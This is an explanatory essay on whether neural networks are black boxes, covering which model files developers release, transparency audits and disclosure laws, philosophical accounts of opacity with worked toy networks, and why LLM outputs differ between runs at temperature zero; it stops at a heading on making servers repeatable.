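# Are neural networks black boxes? What can be reproduced, what can be inspected and what can be explained

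## What is a trained neural network made of, and who can see which parts?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers write a program that adjusts these values repeatedly until the function gives useful outputs on a body of examples, rather than setting them by hand. Such networks recognise faces, flag card fraud and, in the form of large language models like GPT and Claude, write text. People often call them black boxes, meaning either that users cannot see how the system works or that nobody understands its workings, even if they are fully visible.

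People who object to the label "black box" often argue in online discussions that we have the input, the code, the mathematics, the training data and the weights (the values set by training), so we could follow every step from input to output. They grant that tracing a single answer this way might take years, but say the only obstacle is time. They also ask how anyone could reproduce a neural network if nobody knew how it worked.

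Anyone who holds a neural network's weights can read its internal state layer by layer. In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, however, Henry (2026) accepts that the system is a black box for someone who can only send text to a company's server and get text back. Henry, an amateur researcher, describes a university event at which the physicist Barak Shoshany asked the audience which group of people fully understands how modern AI systems work. The usual answer appeared on his slide: "AIs are black boxes; no one fully understands how they actually work!" Henry, who gave a talk that same day arguing that AI is not a black box, agreed that nobody fully understands these systems. He objected that the answer combines two separate claims, that we can't see inside them and that we haven't made sense of what we see.

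Scientific American's *Why We Need to See Inside AI's Black Box*, an essay by a computer scientist, makes the same distinction. It defines a "glass box" as a system whose algorithms, training data and model are all open to anyone, but acknowledges that researchers sometimes call parts of even these systems black boxes because they don't fully understand how deep learning works.

So the objectors draw a conclusion about understanding from a premise about access. The premise is much easier to check, and it is false for the models that most people use. To see how far it is from true, one has to know what the parts of a trained network are.

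### From a neuron to a sentence

The basic unit is the neuron, a small calculation that only loosely resembles a brain cell. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the products and another number called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A popular function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. For example, if a neuron has weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 4, the inputs 2 and 3 give 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 3 + 4 = 2, so it outputs 2. The inputs 2 and 6 give −1, so it outputs 0.

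A layer is a set of neurons that operate in parallel, and its outputs are the inputs to the next layer. The architecture specifies how many layers the network has, how many neurons are in each, and how they are connected. Nearly all current language models use an architecture called the transformer, in which "attention" layers let the computation at one position in a text use numbers from earlier positions.

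Much of the dispute depends on distinguishing weights from activations. The weights (a term that usually includes the biases) stay the same for every input once training is over. The activations are the intermediate results, like the 2 and the 0 above, and they change with the input.

Training begins with random weights. The program takes a batch, which is a small portion of the training data, runs it through the network and measures with a single number, the loss, how far the outputs are from the right ones. It then works out for every weight how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly. This slope is the gradient, and the rule for using it, gradient descent, fits on one line:

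new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Suppose the network is one weight *w*, which multiplies the input. The weight is 1, the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. The network outputs 2, so the squared-error loss is 16. The gradient is −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight moves from 1 to 1.8, the output rises to 3.6, and the loss drops to 5.76. Real training repeats this process for billions of weights over many batches, with refinements to the rule, and no person decides what any particular weight should be.

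Every so often the program saves a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint. Language models usually go through a long first stage called pretraining, on an enormous body of text, and then shorter stages that turn the result into an assistant. People use the weights from the end of the last stage.

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Ordinary code outside the network turns the scores into probabilities, where *z* stands for a token's score and *T* for a setting called the temperature:

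probability of token *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / sum over all tokens *j* of exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

If only three tokens could follow "The cat sat on the", with scores of 2 for *mat*, 1 for *sofa* and 0 for *roof*, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The probability of *mat* would be about 87 per cent at a temperature of 0.5 and 51 per cent at 2. The code then samples, which means it draws one token at random according to these probabilities. It adds the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds. By convention, at a temperature of zero the code always takes the token with the top score instead of drawing at random.

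### What each part lets its holder do

A finished model leaves behind quite a few separate things, and a person can have some of them without the others.

The architecture by itself is a formula without values for its weights. Someone who has only the architecture can count the weights and estimate what the model costs to run, but can't run it. The training code adds the procedure, including the batch size, the learning rate and the filters that the developers applied to the text. With it, an outsider can check how the developers trained the model and, given enough computers, start their own training run.

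Anyone who has the training data can search it. A novelist can look for her book, a privacy regulator for people's medical details, and a researcher for questions from a public test that the model later passed. A separate record, easy to overlook, gives the order of the batches and so shows which texts produced which update to the weights. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator. In training it fixes the initial weights or the shuffling of the data, and in use it fixes the random choice of tokens. Repeating a run requires the seed, but having it does not guarantee the same result.

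Checkpoints let a researcher compare the network at different stages of training or restart from one of them, and many studies have done so. The final weights matter most to ordinary users because, together with the architecture, they let a person run the model on their own machine, change it, train it further and keep using it after the developer stops supporting it.

Developers do not need to release activations. Anyone who has the weights and an input can compute the activations, read them, and overwrite some to see how the output changes. Someone who has only a chat window can do none of this, so releasing the weights makes a big difference to researchers.

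A training log records the loss over time, the crashes and the restarts. A usage log records the exact prompt, the model version and the sampling settings behind a particular answer. Without these details, nobody can later tell exactly what went into the computation. For a closed model, the company has the usage log, and the user has at best a copy of the conversation.

### Who has released what

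Models fall roughly into three classes, depending on what their developers release. A fully open model comes with its weights, training code, training data and checkpoints. An open-weight model comes with the weights but lacks some or all of the rest. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and people use it through a website or an API, which lets other programs send it requests.

Pythia is the older standard example of full openness. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released it in 2023 as a family of models in many sizes, all trained on the same text in the same order, with checkpoints saved during training. The Allen Institute for AI releases its OLMo models in a similar way, and Apertus is a Swiss model that a public consortium trained on public supercomputers.

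In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documents for 41 model releases against 24 requirements for disclosure about pretraining. The releases range from these fully open models to the best-known open-weight families. The table gives the paper's scores for five of them and adds a current closed model for comparison.

| Model (developer) | Weights public | Training code public | Data replicable by outsiders | Score out of 24 |
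|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (EleutherAI) | yes | yes | yes | 17 |
| OLMo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | yes | yes | yes | 17 |
| Apertus (Swiss AI) | yes | yes | yes | 15 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | yes | no | no | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | yes | no | no | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | no | no | no | not in the audit |

None of the 27 open-weight releases in the audit met the requirement for training code or for replicable data. Kimi, the open-weight line of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was not among them. Twenty-three of the 27 gave the size of the training set, but only five adequately explained how the developers had acquired the data. The highest open-weight score was 10, and the lowest fully open score was 14. Islam and Zaman point out that some of this gap results from their method, because they used the availability of code and data both to group the models and to score them.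 A zero means that the documents did not meet the requirement, but the developer may have done what was required without documenting it.

The grouping can't account for changes in scores over time. DeepSeek's first three releases in the audit each scored 6, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3. Meta's Llama went from 10 to 6 and back up to 8. Across 24 comparisons of consecutive releases in the same family, scores fell in 11 and rose in six. Readers therefore can't assume that a new version of a model comes with the same documentation as the last.

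Even among the 14 fully open models, none had documentation that gave the mix of languages in the training data to the standard required, and only three had documentation that gave the mix of subjects. This is a milder kind of gap, since anyone with the data can count for themselves. Still, a model can be fully released without a full description of what is in its files.

Other counts show the same pattern. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, where "open" mostly means that the weights can be downloaded. None of them includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source, asks for. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, only 7 of 39 models came with full documentation of how their makers had selected and cleaned the data. More of the notable models of 2025 were released through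 an API than in any other way, including as open weights, and few came with training code, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), a summary of Stanford's yearly AI Index.

### Scoring the companies

Islam and Zaman took their 24 requirements from a larger scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades companies on how much they publish about their flagship models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition, from December 2025, which has 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on what goes into a model (data, computing power, code), 30 on the model itself, and 36 on its use and effects. The team approached 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of these submitted their own reports, and the team compiled reports on the other six from public documents, with an AI agent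 as a second check. Two people scored each indicator independently, agreeing 89.4 per cent of the time, and every company could contest its scores.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba form a middle group with an average of 36. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download their flagship models but scored only 32 and 26, which put them in the bottom half, so releasing a model's weights does not necessarily make a company transparent.

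The average for 2024 was 58, so the headline was a steep decline. I would be cautious about the size of that drop, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new in 2025, only nine carried over unchanged, and the team deliberately made several indicators stricter. Some of the decline is still real. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, and the share of companies willing to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 per cent.

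On the 34 indicators about what goes into a model, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored three points at most, and Mistral and Midjourney scored none. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for basic information about the model itself, which includes its size and architecture. The flagship models assessed date from the spring of 2025 (o3 for OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 for Google), and the companies have since replaced them. But the claim "we have the code and the weights" was untrue of those models, since outsiders did not even have an official figure for the number of weights.

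### What the law makes developers publish

Training data is the one ingredient on which legislators have forced some disclosure. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, using an official template. The standard is deliberately modest. The AI Office (2025), the European Commission body that enforces these rules, presented stakeholders with wording that requires the summary to be comprehensive in scope "rather than technically detailed" and to take account of trade secrets. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline".

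The duty to publish a summary of training data began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it, and the large companies took advantage of the delay. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, could find no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. They graded five summaries from other developers, mostly small open-source teams, and Apertus got straight A's, which weakens the argument that the task is too burdensome. OpenAI dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) 29 July, four days before enforcement started, and followed it in September with the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

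By the autumn the count had grown to 80 summaries, according to *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. The lab grades the summaries for transparency and usefulness, and has criticized vague and incomplete entries. It gave the GPT-5.5 summary, which follows the template's structure, a C+ and a D+. Part of the problem is the template. Maynard, who collects the summaries on a personal website, noticed that the top band for the amount of text starts at 10 trillion tokens and has no upper limit, so the summaries for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with three billion weights all list the same band.

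California has had a similar law, AB 2013, since January 2026. It requires a high-level summary of the training data under twelve headings. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), who support the law, stress in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* that it does not cover source code or weights. According to Orr (2026) in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, OpenAI's response amounts to saying that the data came from the public internet, licensed datasets, synthetic data, human labellers and users. xAI is challenging the law in court, arguing that it violates the company's trade secrets and freedom of speech. The appeal court had not published a decision by late November 2026, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

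Nobody could use summaries like these to search for a particular book in the training data, let alone to retrain a model. (Other provisions cover the right to have a particular decision explained.) Orr doubts that more detail would help as much as campaigners hope, because a list of what went into a dataset doesn't explain why the developers chose it. That seems right about accountability, but the objection is weaker for inspection, since a researcher with the data and the filtering code can test what the filters removed without knowing anyone's motives.

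ChatGPT is a black box to its users in the ordinary sense that they can't access its weights or activations, and they know its training data only in outline. OpenAI could change this by publishing the files, as EleutherAI, the Allen Institute and the Swiss consortium have done, but having the files wouldn't necessarily let anyone understand the model.

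## If every number can be read, in what sense is the network opaque?

Suppose a developer publishes everything, and someone downloads the model and runs it. She might want to rerun the computation to see whether the same output comes back, or check any multiplication or addition along the way. She might also want to predict what the network will do with an input she hasn't tried, or explain in terms a person can understand why it gave this output rather than another, including what would have changed it. People easily lump these four tasks together, but rerunning and checking need only the numbers and time. Predicting and explaining need something more, which can be shown with a network that has only two hidden units (neurons between the input and the output).

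### A network that a person can understand

The network takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. ReLU, the function described earlier, turns negative sums into zero.

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2 × h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Anyone who can add can rerun this calculation and check every step. But a person could fill in the bottom row correctly without knowing what function the network computes. h1 counts the ones, and h2 is above zero only when both inputs are 1. Subtracting h2 twice from h1 then cancels the count, so the output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Logicians call this function "exclusive or", and a staircase light with a switch at each end works the same way. With this explanation, we can also predict that changing either input would have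 changed the output, which nobody could learn from a single row.

Someone who memorised the four rows could predict those four outputs without understanding them, but couldn't predict the output for any other inputs. For 0.5 and 0.5 the output is 1, and for 2 and 1 it is −1. The description "exclusive or" doesn't cover these cases either. A slightly longer explanation does: only the sum of the inputs matters, and the output rises from 0 to 1 as the sum goes from 0 to 1, then falls at the same rate as the sum grows further. An explanation holds over some range of inputs, so it is worth checking how wide that range is.

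### Different weights, same function

Here is another network.

h1 = ReLU(5 × x1 + 5 × x2 − 5)

h2 = ReLU(10 × x1 + 10 × x2)

y = −0.4 × h1 + 0.1 × h2

Two ReLU networks can give the same output for every possible input even if a line-by-line comparison of their weights finds no matches. We can make the second network from the first by swapping and rescaling its hidden units. If we multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the two changes cancel, because ReLU of ten times a number is ten times ReLU of that number. Any positive factor works, so there are infinitely many such networks.

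Reordering the hidden units adds more possibilities. Two units have two possible orders, but ten have 3,628,800 (10 × 9 × 8 and so on down to 1). Søgaard (2024) mentions this count in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* to show that it can be hard to decide even whether two networks compute the same function.

Conversely, if we change the −2 in the first network to −1, the same two hidden units compute ordinary "or", which is 1 when at least one input is 1. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, describes both patterns as general features of computer models, in which different elements can jointly do the same job and the same elements can do different jobs. This makes it hard to understand a network by reading its weights one at a time, because a unit's contribution depends on how the rest of the network uses its output.

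### Tracing one token by hand

A language model needs roughly two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs about 140 billion operations per token. A person doing one operation per second without stopping would need about 4,400 years to produce a single token, and over two million years to produce an answer of 500 tokens.

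Time is not the only obstacle, and people who say it is also underestimate how long the arithmetic would take a person. A computer does all this arithmetic every time the model runs, and with enough storage it could save the finished trace.

Someone who read all 140 billion lines of arithmetic could look up any activation and confirm that no step went wrong. But her only explanation for why the model continued "The cat sat on the" with *mat* rather than *sofa* would be that the arithmetic ends in a higher score for *mat*. To find out which words in the prompt mattered, she would have to change some and run the model again. Even for exclusive or, we had to compare several short traces to notice the pattern, and nobody will notice one by reading through 140 billion lines.

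Still, reading a network's weights can sometimes explain how it works. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tests this skill by giving a language model a text listing of a network's weights without letting it run the network. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes an older success from vision research. Gonçalves and Welchman trained a network to judge which objects in a scene are nearer, using a pair of images like those from our two eyes. The task requires matching the points in the two images that belong to the same object. By tracing the strength and sign of the trained weights, the researchers found that the network mostly used negative weights to suppress wrong matches, whereas the expected strategies would have used positive weights to detect correct ones. This is the same kind of explanation as the one for exclusive or,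 but the researchers had a precise question about a task that people had already studied for a long time.

A computation can be too long for anyone to check step by step and still be understood. In 1977 Appel and Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer that worked through 1,834 cases for over a month. Nobody can check that run step by step, but Duede and Davey (2024) point out in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that Appel and Haken knew exactly what the computer was doing at each moment, because it was doing what they would have done themselves, only faster. Duede and Davey then imagine a neural network that has learned to judge the same cases. We might know which case the network was working on, but not how it was judging that case. Its weights would be transparent only in what they call a "numerically trivial sense".

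### What philosophers mean by "opaque"

The standard definition of opacity predates the current wave of AI and was written for computer simulations in science. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that matter for what she is trying to know. It is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature prevents her from knowing them all.

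This makes opacity a relation between a process and someone trying to understand it, so the same network can be more opaque to one person than to another. *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* argues that Humphreys's definitions leave room for degrees. That seems right, since a person can know some of the relevant elements and not others. Greif notes that Humphreys even considered that a process might be opaque to humans but not to an AI system.

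Much depends on what counts as "relevant". If the relevant elements are weights and activations, someone with an open model can look up any of them, though she can't hold them all in her head. If they include the rule that connects inputs to outputs, she may not be able to look it up. Humphreys's earlier book, *Extending Ourselves*, allowed for both problems. According to a summary in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book treats a computation as opaque when it is too fast for people to follow in detail, or when no explicit algorithm links the inputs to the outputs. A June 2026 post on the blog Crooked Timber applied the idea to current language models. The post argued that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps to an output in real time, and that it is far from obvious that they always could afterwards.

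*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: a company or state may keep an algorithm secret, people may lack the technical training to read it, or the opacity may come from the nature of machine learning and the scale at which it has to operate to be useful. Publishing the files ends the secrecy and a good programming course provides the training, but neither removes the opacity that comes from the method itself. Pointing out that a network's files are all on the internet therefore answers only the complaint about secrecy.

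*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It has algorithmic transparency if we understand the learning procedure well enough to prove, for instance, that it will settle on a unique solution. The exclusive-or network is easily simulatable, but a 70-billion-weight model is not, because working through its calculations would take a person several thousand years.

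Lipton mainly objected to calling simple types of model interpretable and neural networks uninterpretable. A huge linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Its weights can also be misleading. In his example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes information about old age, infancy or weak immunity.

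The meanings of Lipton's terms have since shifted, so it is worth asking people how they are using them. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) cites Lipton but uses "algorithmic transparency" for models whose mathematical path from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. Read literally, that definition includes any neural network with public weights. Deep networks lacked algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense, because nobody could guarantee in advance that their training would work on a new problem.

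Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, also distinguishes three levels of transparency, but for computer systems in general: the algorithm, the code that realises it, and the way that code runs on particular hardware and data. Duede and Davey apply the first two levels to neural networks and conclude that training is transparent but the trained network is not. Students in a first course often write the training code themselves. But nobody can state the rules by which the trained network turns inputs into outputs, so nobody can see how its numbers carry out those rules either.

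Another philosopher, Boge, distinguishes two kinds of opacity. How-opacity, in the passage that Søgaard quotes, concerns how a network changes its function in response to data, while what-opacity concerns what it has learned. Greif reads the distinction a little differently, as one between how a model operates and what it represents, and observes that progress on one does not guarantee progress on the other. For example, a person could know all the little network's arithmetic without knowing whether 0 and 1 stand for the positions of two light switches or the truth of two statements, because nothing in the weights indicates which.

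Boge thinks what-opacity is unique to deep networks. Søgaard doubts this, because people say that experts can't tell why a given input leads to a given output in several other kinds of machine learning too. If Boge is right, what-opacity must mean something subtly different from this inability.

### The case for "white box"

Some experts reject the label "black box". In *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Winter, Eder and colleagues from the testing company TÜV Austria and the University of Linz propose a way to certify machine learning. They call machine learning models white boxes, or glass boxes, because developers can access every internal state and trace every operation down to the last bit. They argue that complex functions should not be confused with a real black box, where people can only feed in inputs and observe the outputs.

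They have a practical reason for insisting on this. To be sure how a true black box behaves, an inspector would have to try every possible input, which is impossible if the inputs can be any number. An inspector who had tried only the four rows of the exclusive-or table would have no basis for predicting the network's output for 0.5 and 0.5, but one who could read the formula could work out the output for any pair of numbers without testing it. Nobody can do this just by reading a network of realistic size, but access still lets people examine what happens inside.

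None of this shows that anyone understands the model, and Winter and colleagues don't claim that it does. They write, citing Lipton, that reproducibility does not imply any kind of interpretability, and they deliberately leave interpretability out of their definition of a white box. They also concede that the number of operations may make it impossible for a human to understand the process as a whole. Søgaard calls the same networks opaque but agrees that everything in the computation is explicit and that someone could in theory print it out, so the two sides disagree mostly about terminology.

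### Which property makes a network opaque?

Every number in a network can be read, so its opacity must have another cause. Søgaard's paper tests the usual candidates one by one, starting from two definitions. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it predicts output *y* from input *x*. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how, in general, its weights came from its training data. Søgaard compares these two kinds of explanation to two ways a doctor might justify a cancer diagnosis, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray or to earlier patients with the same symptoms who turned out to have cancer.

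To test whether a property makes neural networks opaque, Søgaard adds it to a model that everyone regards as transparent and checks whether the model becomes opaque. His transparent models are small decision trees, which are nested if-then questions, and small "naive Bayes" classifiers, which add up separate pieces of evidence using probabilities counted from the data. He explains that removing the property from a neural network wouldn't settle the question, because the network could stay opaque for other reasons. In the same way, a book with a difficult topic and long sentences would still be hard to read if the sentences were shortened, even though their length was part of the trouble.

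Decision trees and naive Bayes models become opaque when they are large enough. Nobody could follow a decision tree with millions of nested questions. Naive Bayes is a harder case because it treats each piece of evidence independently, so a critic could argue that we can go through a million weights one at a time. Søgaard answers with the example of film reviews. In a 50-word review, we can say that four positive words outweighed two negative ones. In a 100-word review, it might be eight against four. As the reviews get longer, the number of words that matter exceeds what anyone can hold in short-term memory, and often no handful of words determines the classification. Size is therefore enough to cause inference-opacity but not training-opacity, since each weight in a giant naive Bayes model is still easy to calculate from the data.

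The continuous values that neural networks compute with do not explain their opacity either, although people tend to reason better with a plain yes or no. Naive Bayes also uses continuous probabilities, and small versions of it are easy to understand, as is a decision tree that tests whether somebody is above a certain height and age. So restricting a network's weights to two values, which engineers can do, would not make a large network understandable.

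He rules out two more possible causes of opacity in the same way. Functions like ReLU put bends in a network's behaviour, but simple tax systems also have bends, and taxpayers can still work with them. Nobody assigns meanings to hidden units in advance, but scientists constantly work with intermediate quantities, such as mass when they calculate momentum. The exclusive-or network has both features and is still clear. The last possible cause, training on small batches in a particular order, can produce training-opacity but does not affect inference-opacity.

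Søgaard hypothesizes that no small model is inference-opaque. Critics may object that he tests each property alone, while real networks have all of them at once. He replies that many networks lack at least one of the properties, and that he found no opaque small model in the literature. Zerilli, another philosopher, thinks linearity matters more than Søgaard allows, because a person can still inspect a large linear model piece by piece. Søgaard counters with a rule that reports "confident" when a probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2, which is nonlinear but easy to understand.

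His conclusion about size still needs a qualification. A network that adds up a million inputs, with every weight equal to 1, has a million weights but a very short explanation, so the number of weights can't be enough by itself to make a network opaque. The film-review argument works because the weights differ and no small set of them accounts for the result. Size prevents understanding only when there is no shorter description that remains accurate. The four-colour proof is different because two mathematicians could state the rules behind it, even though its run was enormous.

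### Understanding the recipe

Whether a shorter description exists depends largely on the task. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) compares two games. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough never to lose. For Go, nobody knows a compact set of rules that plays at the level of the best networks, despite a long history of instruction books. Object recognition looks more like Go. At the time of the paper, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable values, and even the compressed versions made no sense to people.

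They suspect that this is because the world is full of details that don't follow from anything else. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns tend to hold them, and that a famous song has red ones, but no general principle produces these facts. A network that recognises thousands of kinds of object has to store such facts somewhere, and a description that left them out would describe a worse network. Søgaard makes a related point about summaries of *The Lord of the Rings*. A one-page summary has to omit a lot, and a half-page summary has to omit more. Explanations of networks also become less faithful to the original as they get shorter.

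Lillicrap and Kording conclude that the code that trains a network is far easier to understand than the trained network. Fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and they understand this code and teach students to understand it. The trained network has millions of weights, and even with all of them available, they could not say how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights. They propose a demanding test for when trained networks are no longer so much harder to understand than the code, which is that we have a language for describing them in which a programmer could write a good one directly, without any training.

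People can reproduce a neural network without understanding how the trained network works because they understand the recipe for making it. They can even improve the result by changing the architecture or the loss and training again. But knowing the recipe doesn't explain why a particular network classified a particular photograph as a dog. Lillicrap and Kording were writing in 2019, before most of the current tools for looking inside language models existed, so their pessimism about understanding trained networks may become outdated sooner than their point about the code.

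Lillicrap and Kording say that training is the part people understand, Lipton says that people don't understand it, and Søgaard calls it opaque. The three claims are compatible. Lillicrap and Kording mean that we know what each line of the training program does. Lipton means that nobody could prove in advance that the program would succeed. Søgaard means that nobody can tell from a finished weight which examples made it 0.31 rather than 0.29.

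## Can the same output be produced twice?

People who ask a chatbot the same question twice usually get two different answers, and engineers know why. Most of the variation is deliberate, because the code around the network draws each token at random. The rest comes from rounding. Engineers can now remove nearly all of it for models that run on their own machines, but this makes the models slower.

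### Random draws

A program uses a formula to generate its random numbers one after another from the seed, so the same seed always gives the same series. In the earlier example, *mat*, *sofa* and *roof* had probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The code can take the next random number between 0 and 1 and pick *mat* if it is below 0.67, *sofa* if it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and *roof* otherwise. If the seed produces 0.7, the code picks *sofa* every time. At a temperature of 0.5, where *mat* has a probability of 87 per cent, the code picks *mat* for the same 0.7. Anyone who wants to repeat an answer therefore needs the temperature as well as the seed.

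Servers complicate this because they process many users' requests together, in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a request has to get the same random numbers even if its place in the batch changes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a solution in SGLang, a popular open-source program for running language models on servers. SGLang's developers replaced the standard sampling function with one that computes each request's random numbers from that request's own seed.

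At temperature zero the code draws nothing, so the output ought to be the same every time.

### Different answers at temperature zero

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines, tested this with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

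The explanation starts with rounding. Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits, so a computer rounds the result of each addition to fit, and the order of the additions can change the sum. For example, a computer calculates (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding when it is added to 1e20 (1 followed by 20 zeros), but it calculates 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) as 0.1. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different sums, all very close to the true sum of zero.

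Rounding can't be the whole explanation, since a computer that adds the same numbers in the same order always gets the same result. A GPU, the type of chip that runs most neural networks, has many cores working in parallel, and some GPU programs add up the cores' results in whatever order they arrive, which is unpredictable. The programs that run a trained language model almost never do this, although people often give it as the explanation. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

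The batch size does change from one run to the next. To keep all the cores busy, GPU code divides up a long sum differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a list of four numbers. In a small batch, two cores share the list and compute (a + b) + (c + d). In a larger batch, each core adds a whole list from left to right. If the list is 1000, 4, 4, 4 and the computer keeps three significant digits, the two cores end up with 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. The single core adds the 4s one at a time, and each time 1004 rounds back to 1000, so it ends up with 1000.

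An answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, although nothing they write gets into it. If exactly the same requests arrived together again, the server would give the same outputs. The service looks random to a user only because she can't see or control the other requests. The same effect occurs in image generators. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) measured it and found no tested fix for image generators.

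### From a rounding error to a different text

Most rounding errors don't change the output, because the top token's score is usually well above the runner-up's. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured this gap at 2.6 million positions in texts from three small open-weight models. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model. Even a gap of 4 makes the top token about 55 times as probable as the runner-up. But at about 1 per cent of positions the gap was below 0.1, and moving the model to another type of GPU typically changed the gap by about 0.06.

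*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two runs in which a model ranked the next word differently for the same question. In one run, *know* had a probability of 49.75 per cent and *have* had 43.91 per cent, so the code chose *know*. In the other, *have* was ahead by 46.65 per cent to 46.64.

Long answers contain more of these near-ties. If each token has a probability *p* of flipping, the probability that an answer of *L* tokens diverges somewhere is

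1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

If the chance of diverging is one in a thousand at each token, the chance that an answer diverges is about 10 per cent for 100 tokens, 63 per cent for 1,000 and almost 100 per cent for 10,000. Cooper and colleagues used this formula to predict how many answers would diverge in their experiments, and their predictions were typically about one and a half times the measured rates.

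Once two runs differ by a token, the network is continuing a different text in each. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server, with 512 tokens per answer. Most pairs of answers matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, another usually followed almost immediately.

This matters when comparing models by their test scores. Yuan and colleagues ran the same tests at temperature zero under 12 settings: two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One model they tested was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering. On 30 competition math problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 settings, which implies a gap of more than 17 points between the best and worst settings. The length of its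 answer to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. For two models that don't write long chains of thought, accuracy varied by less than 2 points and answer length by about 120 to 210 tokens.

Language models commonly run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, which is so coarse that it stores 1.00012 as exactly 1. On a larger set of mathematics problems, more than 90 per cent of the reasoning model's answers diverged in BF16, but only 2.2 per cent did in a 32-bit format, which takes twice as much memory and time. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend 32 bits for anyone who reports a single run at temperature zero. Otherwise, they advise sampling many times and reporting the average with error bars. A claim that one model beats another by a couple of points on 30 problems deserves little trust without one of these precautions.

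### Making a server repeatable

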